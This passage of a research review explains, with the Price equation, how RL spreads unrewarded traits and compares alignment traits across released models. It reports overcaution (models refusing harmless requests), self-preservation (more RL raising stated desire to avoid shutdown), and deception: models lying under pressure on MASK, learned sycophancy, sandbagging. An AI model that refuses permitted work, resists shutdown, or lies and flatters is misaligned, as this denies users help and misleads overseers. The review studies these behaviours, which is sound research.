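The theorems about strong selection depend on a joint distribution that nobody knows. But for a single RL update, an exact formula gives the change in a trait's average for any distribution. Soubki and colleagues use this formula to study what they call trait hitchhiking, in which RL makes a trait more or less common even though the reward does not target it.

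Each RL update makes some responses more likely, so any unrewarded trait that those responses tend to share also becomes more common. Animal breeding works in a similar way. From 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

### The Price equation

Let $s_t(y)$ be the trait score of a prompt and response $y$ at step $t$, and let $P_t(y)$ be the probability of that pair. The trait level is then

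$$T_t = \sum_y P_t(y)\,s_t(y) = E[s_t]$$

The weight $\omega(y) = P_{t+1}(y)/P_t(y)$ measures how much an update changes the probability of a pair $y$, so a weight of 1.4 means that the pair became 40% more likely. The new probabilities must add up to 1, so the average weight under the old model is 1.

Since $P_{t+1} = P_t\,\omega$, we can write the new trait level as an average under the old model, $T_{t+1} = E[\omega s_{t+1}]$. The score itself may also have changed, by $\Delta s = s_{t+1} - s_t$. Subtracting the old level gives

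$$\Delta T = E[\omega s_t] - E[s_t] + E[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Because $E[\omega] = 1$, the second term equals $E[\omega]E[s_t]$, and the first two terms together are the definition of a covariance:

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s_t) + E[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution. Biologists call the covariance the selection term and the remainder the transmission term. If a trait depends only on the text, as politeness does, the transmission term is zero, because a text gets the same score whichever checkpoint wrote it. The transmission term matters for traits that researchers measure inside the model, because training can change the activity that a given text produces.

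Suppose a model has four equally likely responses to a prompt, two of which show a trait.

| Response | Trait score | Old probability | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 25% | 1.4 | 35% |
| B | 1 | 25% | 1.0 | 25% |
| C | 0 | 25% | 0.9 | 22.5% |
| D | 0 | 25% | 0.7 | 17.5% |

The trait level rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This increase of 0.1 equals the covariance of weight and score, which is the average of their product, (1.4 + 1.0)/4 = 0.6, minus the product of their averages, 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

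For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the selection term simplifies to

$$\Delta T = T(1-T)\,(\bar\omega_1 - \bar\omega_0)$$

where $\bar\omega_1$ and $\bar\omega_0$ are the average weights of responses with and without the trait, here 1.2 and 0.8. If only 1% of responses had the trait, the same gap of 0.4 would raise its level by just 0.4 percentage points. Selection cannot change a trait that every response has, or that none has.

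The equation follows from definitions alone, so it holds for any training method. Some biologists consider it vacuous for that reason, and have compared it to a footballer explaining that he plans to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that this explanation is useful to a child who is still learning the game. The equation is useful here in the same limited way, because it identifies the quantity that matters as the covariance between the trait and the weights. The reward does not appear in that covariance.

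### From rewards to weights

The reward affects a trait only through the weights. In the simplest case, an update raises each response's weight in proportion to how far its reward is above average, so $\omega = 1 + \eta(r - \bar r)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The selection term is then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) = \eta\,\rho\,\sigma_r\,\sigma_s$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and trait, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_s$ are their standard deviations. The trait rises if it correlates positively with the reward among the model's current responses. It moves further if responses vary a lot in both.

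Reweighting responses by reward changes a trait's average only if the trait correlates with reward among responses to the same prompt. Training changes the responses but not the mix of prompts, so the weights average 1 for each prompt. Suppose a model rewarded for correct answers is more polite on easy questions, which it also gets right more often, but its right and wrong answers to any one question are equally polite. Politeness then correlates with reward across all responses, but reweighting each prompt's responses by their reward would leave average politeness unchanged.

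Real updates don't follow the simple rule exactly, because a neural network uses the same parameters for all its responses, so reinforcing one changes the probability of others. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a related formula that uses a covariance with the advantage (how far a response's reward exceeds the average) to predict how varied a model's outputs will be. The predictions correlated only weakly with the measured changes, perhaps because the derivation assumes a simpler optimizer than is used in practice. A trait's correlation with reward is therefore only a guide to the direction in which the trait will change, while its covariance with the actual weights gives the exact change.

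### A trait with no effect on the reward

All three experiments by Soubki and colleagues used versions of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RL method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The first experiment replaced the language model with a table of 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Each response had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward. Some responses also had a trait that was associated with quality but had no effect on the reward.

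The team varied how strongly the trait was associated with quality and how common it was at the start, but kept the rewards the same. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when the association was positive and less common when it was negative. The Price equation reproduced each curve exactly, as it must when every probability is known.

For a language model, researchers have to estimate the covariance from samples. They draw responses from one checkpoint, score them for the trait, and calculate how likely the next checkpoint is to produce the same responses. In the table experiment, 64 samples per update were enough to estimate the total change to within about 0.005.

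### Learning to follow wrong hints

The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small chat model, on arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included a user's suggestion, such as "My guess is B", except in a control version. The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 for anything else, whether or not the model agreed with the user. The suggestions were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version. Each version had three runs of 100 updates.

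To measure sycophancy, the team asked the model 512 other questions twice each, with a different wrong hint each time. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the user suggested it. This difference is 0 if hints have no influence and 1 if the model always copies them.

When hints were right 50% of the time, one of the three runs ended up following almost every wrong hint. Two of three runs did so at 75%, and two of three at 90%. The influence of hints stayed near zero in the 10%, 25% and control versions. The covariance estimates, averaged over the runs, came within 0.016 of the measured change in every version.

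Copying the hint is the better strategy when the hint is right more often than the model's own arithmetic. A model that guesses among four options therefore does better by copying if hints are right more than 25% of the time. But the control runs reached 99% accuracy on questions without hints, and at that accuracy copying is worse even when hints are right 90% of the time. If a model learned arithmetic soon enough, following hints would have become negatively correlated with reward.

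The GRPO set-up may explain why some runs never made this switch. Once all eight responses to a question copy the hint, they receive the same reward. None is above average, so that question contributes nothing to the update. If copying spreads before the model learns arithmetic, few calculated answers may be left to reinforce. This would also explain why runs with identical hints ended so differently, although the experiment didn't test this explanation.

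Following hints differs from the trait in the table experiment because it helped the model earn rewards. It is better described as a shortcut than as a harmless trait that accompanies good answers, even though agreement was not an explicit part of the reward. Other kinds of hint may be less risky. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model partial solutions during RL and argues that it did not become dependent on them. A model whose hints were gradually withdrawn during training averaged 62.6, while one that kept them throughout averaged 60.8. This is weak evidence against dependence, since a model that relied on its hints would also do worse without them.

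### Following features inside a model

In the third experiment, the team trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and rewarded correct answers. They measured traits with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. From 32,768 features, they chose the five most positively correlated with reward at the start, the five most negatively correlated, and five with almost no correlation. They trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features, which kept the transmission term at zero.

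The positively correlated features generally rose and the negatively correlated ones generally fell, but they levelled off after three to five of the 20 updates. The model's accuracy on the training questions kept improving throughout, from about 16% in the first few batches to 63% in the last few. So the model was still learning after the plateau, but reinforcement no longer favoured responses with more or less of these features. The team didn't identify what the features represented, so we can't tell which traits these were.

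Across individual updates, the estimated changes had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones. The equation is necessarily true, so this close match supports the sampling method. The initial correlations with reward predicted the changes less accurately, partly because the team calculated them across all questions together. A feature could therefore correlate with reward just because it was more active on easy questions.

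In another experiment, the team trained every layer, so the same text could produce different feature scores at different checkpoints. The transmission term, which measures this shift, was on average 55% as large as the total change for features positively correlated with reward, but only 2% for negatively correlated ones. One feature had an initial correlation of 0.26 with reward, and reinforcement alone would have raised its level by about 0.10 over the first three updates. But the same texts came to activate it less, which lowered its level by about 0.15, so it fell overall. An internal measure of honesty could mislead a developer in the same way. It might drop because the model represents honesty differently, even if its responses are no less honest.

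### Why the starting correlation isn't enough

An unrewarded trait changes at each step according to its covariance with the weights at that step. This covariance changes as training makes some responses rare and others common. In the hint experiment, better arithmetic would have made a useful shortcut counterproductive. In the feature experiment, the covariance faded within a few updates.

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, found that RL doesn't always make the most accurate answer format dominant. They pretrained models of 150 million parameters on maths solutions in several formats, then applied RL that rewarded only correct answers. One format usually became dominant within the first pass through the training questions. In one model, 62% of the initial answers were in a code format from the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28% were in the more accurate TinyGSM format,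 which became dominant during RL. When the team doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 data in pretraining, the initial shares were similar and TinyGSM's format was still more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1's format became dominant and the final accuracy was lower.

In that second run, the weights must have favoured a format that was right less often, so a prediction based on the initial accuracies would have named the wrong final format. Model size also affected the outcome, and models with a billion parameters tended to settle on ordinary language instead of code. A stronger KL penalty preserved some variety in format, with similar final accuracy.

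Longer runs leave more time for such changes. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, rewarding only correct answers and a required format (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Reflective words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. The team also doubled the maximum response length around step 8,200, which left room for more of these words, so reinforcement of reflection may not explain the whole increase. Still, an experiment of 20 or 100 steps could not have revealed such a late change.

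### The training prompts matter too

The choice of prompts can determine whether a trait correlates positively or negatively with reward. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on maths problems that all had answers. Every prompt allowed the model to reply "I don't know" if necessary, but this reply never earned a reward, while a guess sometimes did. In some cases, RL cut the rate of this reply on unanswerable questions by more than 80%. On one set of unanswerable maths problems, none of the four models gave it more than 8% of the time after training.

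The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. Three of the models gave this reply to about 80% or more of the unanswerable problems in that set, but the smallest model did so for only 4%. The same three also gave "I don't know" answers much more often on unanswerable factual questions. Accuracy on ordinary maths usually fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, and by up to 10 on a small set of contest problems. RL on the original problems had damaged a form of honesty because none of those problems rewarded it.

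The drop also occurred on questions unlike those in training. The reward never scored responses to them, so although the Price equation still holds there, the weights depend on how the network generalizes. OpenAI's *where the goblins came from* describes a similar spread. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures, and mentions of goblins then spread more widely.

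### Explaining a change and forecasting one

Calculating the weights requires both the old model and the new one, so the Price equation can explain a change only after the update. Forecasting two updates ahead would also require knowing how the first will change the covariance, which depends on further details of the joint distribution that also change. Soubki and colleagues note that a forecast therefore needs an extra assumption. Joint normality would be enough in the idealized case of the previous section, where optimizing one trait left its correlation with the other at 0.8, but a trait that responses either have or lack isn't normally distributed.

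Other forecasts start from the training data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) compared the chosen and rejected responses in a DPO dataset to predict which internal features training would strengthen. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the measured changes for general features, but only 58% when they concerned particular kinds of prompt. DPO may be easier to forecast than RL because its response pairs stay the same during training, whereas RL draws new responses from a changing model.

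*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicts whether training data will make a model broadly misaligned, but so far only for SFT on sets of 1,000 examples. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studied unintended behaviours that models had learned in SFT and found no simple way to predict whether DPO and RL would strengthen or weaken them. The experiments on hitchhiking don't fill this gap, because they used models with at most two billion parameters and the only recognizable trait they studied was a narrow form of sycophancy.

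### Penalizing an unwanted trait

If RL is amplifying an unwanted trait, Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \lambda s$$

Here $s$ is the trait score and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. They didn't test this, but the simple rule for the weights gives a first estimate of how strong the penalty should be. The covariance between the new reward and the trait is $\operatorname{Cov}(r,s) - \lambda\operatorname{Var}(s)$, which is zero when

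$$\lambda = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r,s)}{\operatorname{Var}(s)}$$

In the example with four responses, if each weight is 1 plus the difference between a response's reward and the average, then λ = 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. The weights become 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9, and the trait level stays at 0.5. Response A still becomes more likely relative to B, and C relative to D, so the model continues to learn from differences unrelated to the trait. But average reward, not counting the penalty, rises by only 0.025 instead of 0.065. The right penalty strength also changes with the covariance, so a fixed penalty may be too weak early in training and too strong later.

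DeepSeek used a similar correction when its models began to mix languages in their reasoning. It added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, language consistency gradually worsened without this reward. With it, consistency stayed stable, maths performance was about the same and coding performance fell slightly.

A penalty can also affect traits that the developer wanted to keep. It changes another trait $u$'s covariance with reward by $-\lambda\operatorname{Cov}(s,u)$, so it pushes down anything positively correlated with the unwanted trait $s$. When Bhalla and colleagues applied the same formula in DPO, penalizing one formatting habit, such as bold text, often reduced others, such as emoji and tables. Penalties based on narrower internal features affected the other habits less, but they also reduced the targeted habit less.

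They had less success with sycophancy. Increasing the penalty only returned it to about its level before DPO, which was already high. Very large penalties reduced general accuracy without reducing sycophancy further. The team attributes this to the preference data, which contained few clearly sycophantic responses. With so little variation in sycophancy, even a large penalty gives training few differences to act on.

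## Correlations between traits across released models

Most evidence on whether real traits go together comes from giving many finished models the same tests, whereas the formulas and small experiments so far follow one model as selection or training changes it. Two such studies from 2026 reached conflicting conclusions. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden concluded that a single general factor underlies most alignment behaviours. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues rejected a single factor in favour of three.

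### What a factor is

Researchers use factor analysis to explain the correlations among many scores with a few underlying dimensions. With one factor, the score of model $j$ on test $i$, in standard deviations from the average, is

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_i f_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $f_j$ is the model's position on the factor, $\lambda_i$ is the test's loading (how strongly its scores depend on the factor), and $e_{ij}$ is the part of the score specific to that test. If the specific parts are independent, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. If some tests correlate much more than these products predict, explaining the data requires a second factor.

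A factor summarizes correlations without identifying their cause. Tests of honesty and privacy could share a factor because models have something like a general good character, because more capable models do better on both, or because some companies work harder on both.

### One general factor in 37 behaviours

Petrova and Burden wrote 904 scenarios that put models under pressure. In one, a user wants help polishing a pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model objects, the user points out that WeWork and Uber lost money for years, and then mentions having raised $2 million before. Claude Opus 4.5 scored every response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

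Principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, gave a first component that explained 60.2% of the variance and a second that explained only 7.8%. Avoiding strategic deception had the highest loading on the first component, 0.963. Resisting sycophancy had a loading of 0.885, and not sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) had one of 0.232. Multiplying two traits' loadings predicts some correlations well. For strategic deception and general deception, the product is 0.92 and the measured correlation is 0.93.

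Petrova and Burden argue that the factor is robust because several indicators agree. Besides the share of variance, they cite the mostly positive correlations and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978 (a measure of how consistently a set of tests ranks the same cases). But these are largely the same fact in different forms. If all 37 behaviours correlated at exactly 0.54, the observed mean, the first component would explain

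$$\frac{1 + 36 \times 0.54}{37} \approx 55\%$$

of the variance, and alpha would be 0.978. The evidence for the factor is therefore the correlations themselves, and these come from only 24 models. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the structure may not be stable with fewer models than behaviours.

Self-preservation was the only exception, with a loading of −0.113. Petrova and Burden suggest that it conflicts with general alignment and may need separate training. The data can't support this, because its most negative correlation with any other behaviour was −0.26, and with 24 models a correlation must reach about 0.40 in size to be statistically distinguishable from zero. The direction is also unclear. The scoring guide gives a 5 to a model that supports keeping its own kill switch, so a negative loading would mean that models with better overall scores supported shutdown slightly less.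 Petrova and Burden interpret it the opposite way, as less self-preservation in those models.

### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 models on eight existing safety benchmarks, and had complete enough data on 134 of them for factor analysis. They first used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to convert each model's answers on a benchmark into one ability score. The chance that model $m$ passes question $i$ is

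$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty and $a_i$ is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time if the discrimination is 2, but only 62% of the time if it is 0.5. "Ability" here can simply mean a tendency to refuse, since refusing is how a model passes a question that asks for something harmful.

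The team then ran a factor analysis on the eight abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the answers were scored |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | text similarity; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | matching set phrases |

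Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm but near zero with truthfulness. These factor names are only approximate. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, for example, but its scores grouped with those of TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Despite the near-zero correlation between refusal strictness and truthfulness, TruthfulQA had a correlation of −0.56 with AHB, one of the refusal tests. Some statistical criteria favoured two factors over three, so the team considers only the existence of at least two dimensions to be robust.

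The clearest conflict was within the first factor. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and a model passes by answering them. Its scores correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with those on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so models better at refusing harmful requests were usually worse at answering harmless ones. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern of over-refusal among more than 120 models. It reports that one model scored 99.3 out of 100 on safety alignment but refused a third of harmless requests.

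### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' results probably differ mostly because they used different tests. None of Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours measures over-refusal, the trait that conflicted most clearly with safety in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study. The average correlation among all eight benchmarks in that study was only 0.10, but among a cluster of five harm benchmarks it was 0.57, close to Petrova and Burden's 0.54.

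The single factor can seem even clearer when the tests are narrower. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed answers to MultiJail, a benchmark of harmful requests in several languages, and found one dominant factor, which it interprets as a shared mechanism for refusing different kinds of harm. This is good evidence that these refusals are correlated, but every question on the benchmark tests refusal, so the result is little evidence about other traits.

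Averaging a broad set of tests can hide correlations between individual tests. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.04 between a new test of refusing harmful requests and the average of nine older tests, all labelled as safety tests. The older refusal tests correlated positively with the new one, but two tests based on content-moderation software correlated negatively and helped to cancel them out. The paper attributes the negative correlations to the scoring, because models that refused most requests gave the software little text to assess and received low scores despite behaving safely.

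Tests with similar names can also measure different things. TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, while Petrova and Burden tested whether models stay honest when users push them. So truthfulness could be unrelated to refusal in one study while honesty and safety correlate in the other. Petrova and Burden's test of respecting users' privacy had a loading of 0.927, but Deniz and colleagues found privacy almost independent of the other traits they measured. Their concept of privacy includes leaks of memorized training data, which have little to do with how a model declines to look up a stranger's address.

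Scoring can also create correlations. If one judge scores every behaviour, anything it generally rates highly, such as a careful tone, will raise all the scores together. Petrova and Burden checked about 450 conversations with judge models from two other companies, whose scores correlated with those of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.77 and 0.72. People's ratings of 50 conversations also agreed well with Claude Opus 4.5's (0.84). These checks make it unlikely that the judge's scores are arbitrary, but all the judges could still favour the same tone. When asked which specific faults a response showed, people and the AI judge rarely picked the same ones. In the three-factor study, AdvBench and Health-ORSC were the only benchmarks scored by matching set phrases, so their separate factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

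The choice of models can change a correlation too. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared R-Judge, in which models judge whether something is unsafe, with AgentHarm, which measures compliance with harmful requests. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models, an apparent trade-off, but +0.02 across 18. Its sample included models with as few as a billion parameters. Petrova and Burden tested 24 widely used models, of which the best three came from Anthropic and OpenAI and the worst nine all had downloadable weights. Neither team ran the other's tests, so we can't say exactly how much of the disagreement between their results comes from the models rather than the tests.

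### Capability as a common cause

To see how far capability accounts for the general factor, Petrova and Burden correlated the factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many capability tests. Across 19 of their models, the correlation was 0.72, so the two measures share about 52% of their variance.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In a one-factor model, a typical correlation of 0.54 between behaviours corresponds to loadings of about 0.73. If capability is related to each behaviour only through the general factor, each behaviour correlates with capability at about 0.72 × 0.73 = 0.53. The correlation that remains among equally capable models is then

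$$\frac{0.54 - 0.53^2}{1 - 0.53^2} \approx 0.36$$

Capability could explain a good part of the correlations, but probably not all of them. The figure could be too high or too low. An imperfect index removes too little of capability's effect. But the companies with the most capable models may also do the most alignment work, in which case the calculation also removes some of the effect of that work.

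In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave 26 chat models twelve capability tests and used the first principal component of the results as a capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on safety tests, where higher scores meant safer behaviour.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognizing moral considerations | 0.82 |
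| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MACHIAVELLI | behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were at least as strongly correlated with capability as an ordinary capability test. The title refers to the risk that a developer will present such capability gains as safety progress. The table also suggests a difference between knowing what is right and doing it, though the team warns against relying on this distinction without measuring each test.

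The correlation between calibration and capability depends on how calibration is measured. The Brier score averages the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the actual outcomes, so a model can improve its score by becoming more accurate. The score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96. Root mean squared calibration error compares confidence with accuracy directly, and its correlation with accuracy was only 0.20. Someone who used the Brier score would conclude that calibration improves almost automatically with accuracy.

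Later results also depend on the test. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models take dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity, and found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and ratings of general quality. Highly capable models can also differ widely in safety. A dashboard introduced in late 2025 in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* ranked Gemini 3 Pro first on capability but ninth for safety on an index of six risky behaviours. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second on capability and first for safety.

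Some correlations remain after controlling for capability. After adjusting for general knowledge, *Safety, or Just Capability?* found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation shows that two tests of the same trait can agree but isn't evidence for a general factor.

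### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

A model may give a false answer because it doesn't know the truth, or it may know the truth and say something else. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these cases. For each of 1,500 examples, the researchers asked a neutral question to find out what the model believed, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020. They asked three times, sometimes with related questions, to check that the answer was stable. They then gave the model a reason to state something false, for example by asking it to write on behalf of an organization that would benefit. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's belief, and measured accuracy by whether the belief was true.

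Among 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. In the main results, Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. When researchers later asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched the automatic labels 83.6% of the time.

The negative correlation may partly come from the scoring. A model with no stable belief cannot lie under this definition, so it is scored as honest. Suppose two models each lie on half of the questions where they have a stable belief. If one has stable beliefs on 60% of the questions and the other on 90%, their lie rates are 30% and 45%. Ren and colleagues found that larger models hold more consistent beliefs. In a post about *The MASK Benchmark*, they reported that other versions of the score gave weaker but still negative correlations. They concluded that honesty does not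 improve with scale, but weren't confident that it gets worse.

More recent scores vary widely. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, models score from about 42 to 96, where 100 would mean no lies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 72, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95 with extended reasoning. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scores 45. In Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, only four models scored above 80 and 30% scored below 50. These large differences between developers suggest that how a model is trained affects honesty under pressure at least as much as its scale.

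Extra reasoning, which usually improves performance on hard problems, had no consistent effect on honesty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82 with extended reasoning and 72 without it. But o3-mini scored 47 at its highest reasoning setting and 50 at its lowest, a difference within the margin of error.

### Model size and the amount of RL

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) found that some undesirable traits increase with model size or with RL from human feedback. Larger models were more likely to repeat back the user's preferred answer, and more RL led models to express stronger political views and a greater desire to avoid shutdown. The team compared models from one developer, so differences between companies can't explain these results. They used language models to write large numbers of test questions, but many of these asked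 what a model would prefer or agree with, which may differ from what it would do.

The correlation of −0.67 in *Safetywashing* fits the result for size. It was almost the same (−0.66) for base models, which have had no chat training, so post-training can't be the only cause of the link between capability and sycophancy.

By 2026 the relationship seems to have reversed, at least on Petrova and Burden's test. Resistance to sycophancy correlated at 0.885 with the general factor, which correlated at 0.72 with capability. If both figures held for the same set of models, capability and resistance to sycophancy would have to correlate at 0.31 or higher. The tests differ, so some of the apparent change may not be real. But developers have had years since 2022 to train against sycophancy, and changes in what they train for can change a correlation across models.

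### What a comparison of finished models leaves open

Petrova and Burden suggest that if alignment behaviours share a common factor, training one may improve the others. But the correlations they found would look the same if training one had no effect on the others. Suppose some companies build separate training sets for honesty, privacy and resistance to manipulation, while others build none. Models from the first group will score higher on all three traits, even if each training set improves only one trait. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that similar training across companies could have produced the factor.

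Negative correlations are equally hard to interpret. Models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones, but this may be because few developers have trained on enough harmless requests that look dangerous. The correlation doesn't show that a developer who trained on both harmful requests and these harmless ones would face the same trade-off.

Release decisions also affect the data. If training for warmth made a model badly dishonest, its developer would probably fix it or never release it, so comparisons of released models leave out many of the failures that matter most here. Choosing models by their overall score can also lower the correlations among those that remain, as in the earlier calculation. Developers still release some models with serious failures. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post, xAI set a limit of 50% for dishonesty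 on MASK and a week later announced a coding model with a rate of 71.9%, arguing that few people would use it as a general assistant.

The number of models overstates the amount of independent evidence. Petrova and Burden's 24 models came from only nine developers, including four Qwen models from Alibaba, and models from one developer often share data and training methods. Developers also considered all 24 models finished, so the scores can't show whether an extremal Goodhart effect would have appeared with further optimization.

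Comparing related models removes some of these problems. Deniz and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 3.8 points higher overall than its predecessor but 21.7 points lower on privacy, and most of the model families they examined had a similar drop in privacy between generations. Among models with the same base architecture, they found that one form of distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, reduced robustness to adversarial prompts from 56.9 to 2.6 while preserving much of the apparent capability. So even when two traits are correlated across released models, one can be much worse in a closely related model while the other stays similar or improves. But developers change many things between releases, so we need intermediate checkpoints to find out which stage of training caused the change.

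## Following traits from pretraining through post-training

Most developers release only finished models, but a few open projects also release their post-training data and a checkpoint from the end of each training stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) examines three of these projects: OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, which has three billion parameters. The checkpoints before and after a stage share an architecture and all earlier training, so comparing them avoids the differences between developers that complicate comparisons of finished models.

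Comparing a model before and after each training stage shows when a trait changed, but not whether the data, the training method or the amount of training caused it, because a stage changes all three. Each model family also normally provides only one training run. Base models are hard to test because they may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

### Do good traits go together in base models?

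People who worry that optimization separates good traits assume that those traits were correlated beforehand. Researchers have done little to test this assumption in base models. It is also hard to define what the assumption means for a base model, which can write as a careful doctor or as a swindler, so its honesty depends heavily on the prompt.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to six base models and an instruction-tuned version of each. Instruction tuning is post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. In the tuned models, self-regulation (a measure of self-control) was reliably associated with all five of the standard personality traits. In the base models, it was reliably associated with only conscientiousness and agreeableness, and both associations were weaker. But the tuned models also gave more consistent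 answers when asked repeatedly. Random variation in scores weakens correlations, so less noisy measurement may explain part of the difference.

The questionnaires also predicted behaviour poorly. Among 12 tuned models, only about 24% of the associations between a questionnaire trait and a behaviour, such as risk-taking or sycophancy, were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction psychologists expect in people, compared with 50% by chance.

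In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) found, for each of 16 psychological traits, the direction in a model's internal activity that separates high scorers from low scorers. They then compared the similarities between these directions with the correlations between the same traits in 272 Taiwanese students. The match was at most 0.14 in seven base models but reached 0.66 in the largest instruction-tuned model. Yet when they gave a student's answers to one questionnaire to an eight-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3, its predictions for other questionnaires reproduced the human correlations at about full strength. The model had evidently learned in pretraining how traits go together in people, which is different from having those traits itself.

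Some good traits rise together during post-training. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports that scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons between a base model and its tuned version. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that a preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones is small or near zero in base models and emerges through post-training. These results suggest that post-training creates much of the correlation between good traits in finished assistants. The evidence is thin, though, and questionnaires can't show whether a base model's more honest answers are also its more harmless ones.

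### How much of an early disposition survives

Developers can also shape a base model's behaviour deliberately and then check what remains after post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI systems. One model was trained on ordinary data and one on data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

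The team then asked each model to choose between two actions in scenarios involving deception, power-seeking and similar risks. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in only one of the two sets of questions.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
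| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training data included documents about aligned AI. The gap between them shrank from 36 points to 25, so roughly two-thirds of it remained.

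The model trained on documents about misaligned AI scored worst of the four before post-training, but afterwards it scored better than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. A base model's score is therefore an unreliable guide to its rank after post-training.

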